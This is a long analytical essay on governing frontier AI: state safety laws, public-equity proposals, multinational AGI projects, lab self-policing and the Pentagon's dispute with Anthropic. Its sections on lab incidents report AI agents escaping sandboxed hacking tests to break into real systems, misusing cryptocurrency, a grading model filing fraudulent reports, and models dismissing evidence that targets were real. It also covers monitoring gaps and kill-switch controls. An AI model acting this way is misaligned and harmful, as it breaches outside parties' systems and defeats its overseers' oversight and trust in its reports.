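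California's legislature weakened its law before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists late amendments that lowered the maximum penalty from $10m (the final law caps it at $1m per violation) and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The amendments also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so labs need not report some near misses. They exempted risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so the law doesn't cover much of what opponents of state control fear.

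The Illinois audits are weak in a different way, because the lab hires the auditor and writes the framework. An audit can therefore show that a lab kept its promises without showing that the promises were adequate. Still, an outsider with access could catch a lab misreporting its own conduct, and neither California nor New York provides for such a check. The labs also promised outside audits in their voluntary September accord, but a state can punish a lab that refuses one.

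Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier labs operate everywhere. Congress could remove that standard with a single law. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Congress released a bipartisan framework in June that would temporarily override many state AI laws. If Congress passes a law like this soon, the Illinois audits may never begin.

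### Public shareholding

Senator Sanders released the text of his bill on 18 June 2026. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, any company with at least $200m in annual AI sales would have to hand over half its equity as a tax within 90 days. The tax would cover data centers and advanced robotics as well as models, and a younger company would owe it once its sales passed the threshold. Companies with other businesses would have to split them off. The separated parts could not share directors or lend to each other, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

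Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate them from a list drawn up by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety, and others to people representing labor, privacy, public safety and fund management. The commissioners would block decisions that hurt Americans, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

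Owning shares does not always bring that kind of power. Shareholders normally elect directors, who appoint the managers who decide when to release a model. A company can also give some shares more votes than others. Suppose a lab has 998,000 ordinary shares with one vote each and 2,000 founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. The founders receive 0.2% of the profits and cast two-thirds of the votes. A government that bought half of the ordinary shares would receive 49.9% of the profits and cast under 17% of the votes. Ownership and control are also separate at OpenAI, where Microsoft holds a 27% stake but the nonprofit foundation controls the company (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*).

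Sanders's bill accounts for this by taking a proportional share of every kind of equity. According to Cappelletti and Kim, Sanders insists on 50% because he wants the public to have decision-making power. But with exactly half the votes, the commission could defeat a motion but not pass one alone. It could keep hostile directors off a board, but it might have no say over decisions that never go to a shareholder vote, such as the date of a release.

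The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, and 5% of $7tn is $350bn, or roughly $1,000 for every American. Paying that to each person would leave almost nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions. Some labs also have no profits to distribute. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites internal OpenAI documents that project a loss of $14bn for 2026. If the companies paid no dividends and the fund sold 5% of its shares every year to raise the cash, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% within a decade, and the public would lose voting power as the shares were sold.

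Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the tax to drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved but kept its American management or most of its shareholders. It could not tax a new competitor founded in another country.

Sam Altman told Sanders in early June that he too wanted the public to own equity, but could not support 50%. Under the plan he floated in July, every leading American lab would give 5% of its shares to a fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil money. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* notes that this falls well short of government control. The payments would also be much smaller than Sanders's dividend. If the fund paid out 5% a year, OpenAI's contribution of $42.6bn would provide each American with about $6 a year.

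In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may also be making the offer to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. Those benefits would depend heavily on whether citizens received voting rights as well as dividends.

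President Trump's "partnership" is the vaguest of these proposals. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for it. The government acquired its 9.9% stake in Intel by converting grants for chip factories into shares (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*). A deal with the AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress.

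None of these plans has become law. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* described Altman's talks with officials as still "conceptual" after more than a year. On 7 October, Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) still discussed the wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

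### Open Global Investment

Sanders would use shares to give the state power over the labs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would use them to protect the labs from the state. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more ordinary corporations build AGI under five conditions:

- People, funds and governments all over the world can buy shares, including governments that are rivals of the host country.
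- The host government makes it as hard as possible for itself to seize the company.
- The company adopts stricter internal controls than large firms normally have.
- The host government sets safety rules, and may form a partnership with the company.
- Countries add international agreements as far as these prove desirable and feasible.

Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company. A foreign country might own up to 20% of it, and only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy the shares with extra votes. The company would choose its products and customers, but the American government could forbid a release or halt the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. Shareholders everywhere would receive the profits after US taxes.

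In return, the government would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Because the government might break this promise once profits became enormous, Bostrom suggests ways to deter it from doing so. The company could keep some data centers and model weights abroad. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys, and the American data centers would run only while enough of those governments kept sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centers needed four messages, any six countries could stop the data centers by withholding their messages.

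Bostrom also counts on self-interest, because politicians and wealthy people who own shares will oppose confiscation. But owning shares will also give them a reason to oppose a costly safety rule. The host government must be able to stop a dangerous project without being able to ruin its investors, but a two-year halt could both stop the project and ruin them.

Bostrom compares his model with a national project like the Manhattan Project, which he thinks would exclude most of humanity. He measures the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a nationalized project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which is slightly more equal.

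That result reverses if we compare how few people could hold about half the votes. A majority of Americans is about 2% of the world's population. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and share ownership is more concentrated than wealth overall, so that 1% could hold roughly half the votes in Bostrom's company. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under the realistic alternatives. Governments and charities could also buy shares for them.

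Another alternative is a joint laboratory like CERN, the European center for particle physics. Bostrom grants that it might be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to the great powers. But governments would have to fund it and negotiate a treaty, and it would have to protect its secrets while employing staff from many countries. He thinks his own idea is closer to Intelsat, a satellite consortium that governments founded in the 1960s, because its members invested for a return. His model adds private investors and uses company law that courts already know how to enforce. Other countries might still prefer a consortium like Intelsat, which would look more dignified than an American corporation and might not pay American tax. None of these models would by itself stop a rival project.

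*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) collects the main criticisms of Bostrom's model. One is that investors cannot rely on governments to respect their property, perhaps even in the United States. Bostrom replies that this affects whether the model is adopted, not whether it is desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country. But he recommends the model largely because it is practical, so doubts about its adoption count against it. A year after his paper, a senator proposed a tax that would take half of every large AI company, and one Congress cannot stop a later one from passing such a tax.

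Other critics object that the model does little about rogue AI or misuse and does not lead toward a pause. Bostrom answers that governments can add rules for most of these dangers, though he accepts that a pause would need a different proposal. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, objects that the model would reward lab leaders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom thinks it might be wrong to punish people financially for following the incentives of the existing system, and prefers moral criticism. He would accept higher taxes, but not taxes approaching 100%. This reply does not rebut Wei Dai's point about future investors, who will respond to the rewards the model offers them.

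Bostrom says the present system already resembles his model. Cameron reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are approaching public share offerings, which may soon make the resemblance closer. Letting more people buy shares is much easier than getting a government to give up the power to seize a company.

### Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat began as a compromise between a private monopoly and a state project. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US government feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a satellite network serving only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations on a global network. Telephone and telegraph carriers owned half of COMSAT and the general public owned the other half. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

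Two years later the United States, several European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the network. COMSAT managed it and hired other companies to build the satellites. Members put in capital, paid for their use and received a return. Their votes depended on their telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5%, so the United States needed support from some European members. If members still disagreed after 60 days, an additional 8.5% was enough for some of these decisions, which was exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia.

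Permanent agreements replaced these temporary terms in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. By then the network had covered the whole world for four years. The United States had accepted less influence later in exchange for speed and control at the start.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this structure. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. They would hire one or more labs to do the work and would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need permission for any other run above 10²⁷ operations.

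| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders, together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries that follow the project's rules | 10% | Unclear for those that have not joined |
| Later members and companies, in stages | 23% | Countries only |

Profits would be divided in proportion to these shares. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. To deploy a model, publish its weights or set the basic constraints on its behavior, it would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. On the figures above, all nine founders together have 67% of the votes, barely enough, so the United States would need either nearly every founder or some outside votes. But if the unsold and non-voting shares did not count, it would hold over three-quarters of the founders' votes, and only the requirement that six of the nine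 founders consent would restrain it.

That restraint matters only if the United States cannot take the project over. The plan puts half of the data centers in other founding countries and gives the leader of every founding country access to a kill switch. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them so that two-thirds of the founders had to agree to unlock them. A model has to be unlocked to run, however, so whoever controls the building where it runs could still try to take it. If any leader could use the kill switch alone, they could threaten the whole project in any dispute.

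Satellites were also easier to share than AGI would be. Governments had developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies now own nearly all the advanced chips, and AGI would matter more to armies. But the United States depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for its chips, which gives other countries more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964.

Forethought recommends the plan only tentatively. It worries that the plan would lead to more bureaucracy, worse decisions and more concentrated power than well-regulated private development. The project is meant to have a monopoly, at least for a time, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. Whether that makes the world safer depends on how one custodian compares with several.

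### If the first project becomes a government

Forethought defends government leadership because, once AGI exists, AI might improve itself so fast that the project that built it gains an overwhelming advantage over every army and economy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that this project could become a world government without anyone planning it, because its board would decide whom the AI obeys.

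A company would be poorly suited to that role, because corporate boards were not designed to govern political power and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Forethought expects the state to intervene before then anyway, and a hurried takeover would probably leave other countries out. It therefore wants several governments to lead from the start, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a project open to every country on equal terms, and wants a fixed date for renegotiating the arrangement.

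Forethought accepts that a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state can overpower it. A coalition of governments would have more force and fewer rivals able to resist. The safer choice therefore depends on how likely each is to take charge, as well as how likely it is to be a dictatorship if it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a private project has a 5% chance of ending up in charge of the world and a 60% chance of being a dictatorship if it does, for a total risk of 3%. Suppose a coalition's chance of being a dictatorship if it takes charge is only 10%. With a 20% chance of taking charge, its total risk is 2%, lower than the company's. With a 40% chance, its total risk is 4%, which is higher. Forethought does not claim to have settled which is safer, but says the possibility of a world government makes a multilateral project more desirable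 than it would otherwise be.

### The four designs compared

| Power | State safety laws | Sanders's fund | Open Global Investment | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Private investors | Half public, half private | Investors and governments worldwide | Mostly member states |
| Security of the weights | The lab, under a framework it publishes | The lab | The company, under the host's rules | The project, with parts of the weights split among founders |
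| Release authority | The lab | Management, which answers to a board the fund helps elect | The company, subject to the host's veto | Two-thirds of votes and of founders |
| Rules of use | The lab | The lab, under pressure from the fund | The company, and each country's laws | The project, with basic limits set by the same two-thirds rule |
| Inspection | Auditors in Illinois from 2028 | The fund, as a large shareholder | The host, perhaps with officials inside the company | The founders, through the governing board |
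| Power to stop development | The lab | The board, if the fund can win a majority | The host, perhaps also foreign holders of keys | The members by vote, or founders with the kill switch |

Some of these designs could operate together. Bostrom's company would need a host with safety laws, which could include Illinois's audit requirements. Altman's 5% fund could own shares in the company. Sanders's tax would not fit, because it would take half of the investors' shares, which Bostrom wants to rule out. Forethought's project could begin with a lab that already obeyed state law, but the project's members would have to persuade the lab's owners to give up the right to train frontier models on their own.

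## How well the labs have policed themselves

The state laws leave release decisions to the labs, and Forethought's multinational project would also hire labs to do the work. Much therefore depends on whether a private company will restrain itself when doing so means losing money or time. Before 2026, most of the evidence was about the labs' promises. It now includes a series of break-ins by the labs' own AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own.

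### OpenAI's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test meant to be cut off from the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how serious the unauthorized access was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and on 21 July the company said publicly that its models were responsible.

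OpenAI then searched its old records and found more cases. It had published 19 by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. In one, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent made a payment with someone else's cryptocurrency. In the latest, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports on an evaluation. That is a bad sign for self-policing, because labs don't have enough people to read all their test records and must rely on AI to check most of them.

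The breach of an Australian government portal is the best-documented case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from papers tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency's inbox for public tip-offs and said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency. The second delay is well beyond California's 15-day reporting limit, though the rule might not have covered this incident.

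The Australian government was slow too. Its staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it only after nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that an inquiry would consider criminal charges against the company and examine why Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion. The government closed the portal and now plans an AI safety law for 2027.

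Outsiders uncovered some incidents before OpenAI disclosed them. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective showed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German programming wiki (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The company had reportedly known about it for weeks (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Transluce, an independent lab, found those intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed (Görgen, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, 2026).

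### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. It notified the victims on 27 July, although it had trouble reaching one, and published its findings on 30 July. In one case, a model accessed several hundred rows of data in a company's database. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

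Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April.

Anthropic also had to correct its first account of the break-ins. Its search of 141,006 test runs had missed a set of records, which it came across in August while preparing material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet while the models were told everything was simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September because it now thought the models had acted recklessly and had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing strong evidence that their targets were real. A wider search of about 481 million records found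 no other case as severe.

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab found out | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | 19 July, with early signs in late May | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | The Australian government, 24 September |
| German wiki | From mid-May | Reportedly weeks before September | Outside researchers, early September |
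| Commerce Department and SEC | Mid-2026 | After outside researchers found it | OpenAI's confirmation, late September |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | Anthropic, September |

These delays come from two different failures. OpenAI could not have disclosed the Commerce Department intrusion earlier because it did not know about it. It knew about the wiki and Medicare portal incidents but waited to disclose them. Better monitoring would help OpenAI detect incidents, but its delay in disclosing known ones calls for a duty to report. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), METR said on 22 October that a pilot exercise had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but METR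 had not checked that claim.

### What restraint has cost

OpenAI has slowed down several times, even when this put it at some disadvantage. It suspended internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, and restored limited access after adding monitoring (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). After the Hugging Face breach, it locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. The journalist Alex Heath, whom Zvi quotes, reported that OpenAI had paused training of Astra for two weeks and put a larger run on hold. OpenAI also withdrew a planned release in late September, a day before its president signed a safety accord at the White House.

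These decisions count against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, but they are a mild test of it. In the earlier hypothetical race, a lab lost the whole market by waiting six months, and a two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice. Most of the pauses also came after a failure.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the breach. Görgen's summary of the same report adds that employees warned that nobody was monitoring new models adequately during tests, and were told that testing had to move fast to meet the release schedule. If that is accurate, OpenAI turned down a chance to accept a delay before anything went wrong.

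In August the company also dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups (OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026)). This may not mean less safety work, since several teams could do the job better than one, but outsiders can't easily check.

Written commitments have also become weaker. Anthropic retreated from its safety promise in February, before any of these incidents was public. OpenAI had already changed its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed and would announce the decision. Both companies can now cite a careless competitor as a reason to do less about safety.

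The best-known independent scores come from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favors slower AI development and has a panel of outside experts do the grading. Its AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, grades in the D range. No company earned more than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The grades predate the 2026 break-ins, and the institute's views may affect what it chooses to measure, but they suggest that the two labs with the most published incidents were not the least careful.

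### Who could stop a release

A chief executive can postpone a model's release at any time. Self-regulation is harder when the chief executive wants to release a model that someone else in the company thinks is unsafe.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board answered to a nonprofit mission rather than to investors, and it had a clear legal right to dismiss him. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Staff had also been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86bn. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

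The board was not trying to stop a release, and the employees might have accepted a delay to one product more readily than the loss of their chief executive. Still, the episode showed that a board's legal authority gives it little control if the staff and the main investor can take the business elsewhere.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit foundation still appoints those directors. Delaware's attorney general, whose consent the company needed, also secured the power of the foundation's safety committee to halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorney general has some means of defending that power. The committee's independence is less certain, because all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's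 board when the new structure began.

Anthropic instead divides control between a trust and its seven co-founders. According to its filing to go public, which Fortune described in October 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect a majority of the board. The trustees cannot directly own Anthropic shares, so they do not stand to profit from a release as investors do. On almost every other shareholder vote, a single share held through the co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the votes. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing this power. It ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

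This arrangement protects a cautious management from impatient shareholders. If Anthropic held back a profitable model for a year, investors could sell their shares but could not vote the founders out. The arrangement offers much less protection if the founders themselves want to rush a release. The trust could then act only through the directors it elects, who would have to order a delay or replace the chief executive. They might well do so, but they have never publicly overruled Anthropic's management on a release, and the company can amend the trust's powers.

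Other labs have weaker internal checks. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could replace a board that blocked one of his releases. Google's two founders together hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Across the industry, the person most able to stop a release is usually the one who wants to make it, or someone that person can remove. The clearest cases of outsiders overriding a lab in 2026 were the federal restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer.

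### The Joint Commitment

The incidents led to a new set of promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Pieced together from the accounts of Duball, Görgen and Rugaber and colleagues, the four voluntary steps are as follows:

- Each company adopts internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
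- It gives a designated team the power to keep models from breaking into other systems.
- It hires an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
- A committee of its board receives and evaluates the internal and external reports.

The accord has no penalties. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee the industry. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The accord leaves open the possibility of making them law later.

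Outside auditors could do a lot of good. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records in August would have seen the Medicare breach and could have asked why nobody had told Australia. But Görgen observes that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. Under the accord, the auditor would have told OpenAI's board, which could have kept the information to itself. The value of the fourth step also depends on who controls the board, and at Meta the signatory controls it.

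Competitors have some reason to police each other, since one lab's disaster could lead to regulation of them all, but that same risk might make them prefer to keep one another's failures quiet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up their own standards body, which would help decide how labs report incidents. Görgen objects that companies that were slow to report their own incidents should not write those rules. But the labs know their own records best, and a common standard would at least make it harder for one of them to leave out an incident as too minor or too familiar.

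The main outside pressure currently comes from the courts. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm are suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under a California anti-hacking law. If they win, other labs will have a financial reason to contain their agents, but those labs might also become more reluctant to publish evidence that a plaintiff could use.

### Two readings of the disclosures

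Defenders of private custody can cite these disclosures as evidence that the labs act responsibly. Anthropic told victims about break-ins they had not noticed and might never have traced. It published one model's record of its actions, admitted that its own first explanation was wrong, and gave METR wide access to its records and staff. OpenAI published a long technical account that included its own missed warnings, and let METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, issue a separate report on the same day. On 16 September, OpenAI also said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*), which a company that cared only about its image would have had little reason to say.

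Skeptics reply that the labs chose what to tell the public and when. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI admitted its part in it. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called that admission a PR announcement first and an apology second (Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). The skeptics' strongest evidence is the list of six incidents that OpenAI published on 16 September with its new reporting rules. According to Görgen, the list left out the Medicare breach, which the company had reported to Australia six days earlier. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason, such as giving the agency time to fix the flaw, but readers of the list could not know that anything was missing.

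Counts of published incidents are not enough to judge how well labs have policed themselves, because they depend on how much a lab discloses as well as how its models behave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This does not mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often, since a lab that published nothing would have no incidents in the count. The Future of Life Institute's grades have roughly the opposite bias, because its graders rely heavily on what companies publish and can give little credit for careful work that a lab keeps private.

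Comparing a lab's list with one that outsiders compile independently would be more informative. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch are marked. Suppose a lab has published 20 incidents and outside researchers independently find 10. If five of the 10 are already on the lab's list, the lab has disclosed about half of the incidents that could be found, and the true total is around 40. If nine are on it, the total is only about 22. This method works only if both searches cover the same kinds of incident, but outsiders mostly find agents that leave traces on public websites. They also have more reason to publicize a case that the lab left out. The wiki and Commerce Department intrusions are troubling, but they therefore can't be used to estimate what share of its incidents OpenAI has missed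 or withheld.

Someone with access to a lab's internal records could run a better check by comparing the date staff logged each incident with the date the victim heard about it. Longer gaps for embarrassing incidents than for harmless ones would support the skeptics. The comparison should also include near misses, which are the easiest incidents to hide because there is no victim to complain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, along with those that did. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to such a check, since it covers records from outside the period of the four break-ins and lets employees share confidential information. If METR looked widely and found nothing serious that Anthropic had withheld, that would be better evidence of good faith than anything the company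 could publish about itself.

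## How governments have used their power over AI companies

The labs were slow to report their own agents' break-ins, but that supports giving governments more power only if governments would use it with restraint and competence. The best evidence on whether they would comes from the United States in 2026, when the Trump administration twice used existing laws against Anthropic. First the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing to let the military use its models without limits. Then the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models.

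### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses a target and fires without a human decision.

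In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

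Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and force the company to supply it without the restrictions. Lin thought the second threat undermined the first. An official who feared sabotage would be unlikely to want to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying the army, although an army can depend on a product and still distrust its seller.

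Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

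The government's whole written case was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, written after the announcement and dated 2 March. It warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic also went well beyond the law he cited, which covers only certain national security systems. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Whatever one thinks of Anthropic's two restrictions, the government did not use its power carefully, since it had to disown its own announcement in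 court.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under the 2018 law. Lin heard the rest of the case in California.

| Question | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
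| Who can pose a supply chain risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not after delivering a model | Yes, by training restrictions into each new version |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish a critic | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |
| Result | Lin set aside the designation | The exclusion stands |

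Lin found that the government had largely abandoned its original case. It no longer argued that Anthropic could reach into a model already running on military systems, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other lab's model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized the government in the press. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic, and that this violated the company's right to free speech. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

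In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Under the 2018 law, a risk exists if any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On that reading, a supplier that trains its model to refuse a task is a risk even if its motives are good.

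Katsas pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Lin's order describes one case, in which some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention failed while it was using the ordinary commercial version. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Katsas thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin gave the executive's questioning little weight because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use, and nobody had identified an attempt to stop it.

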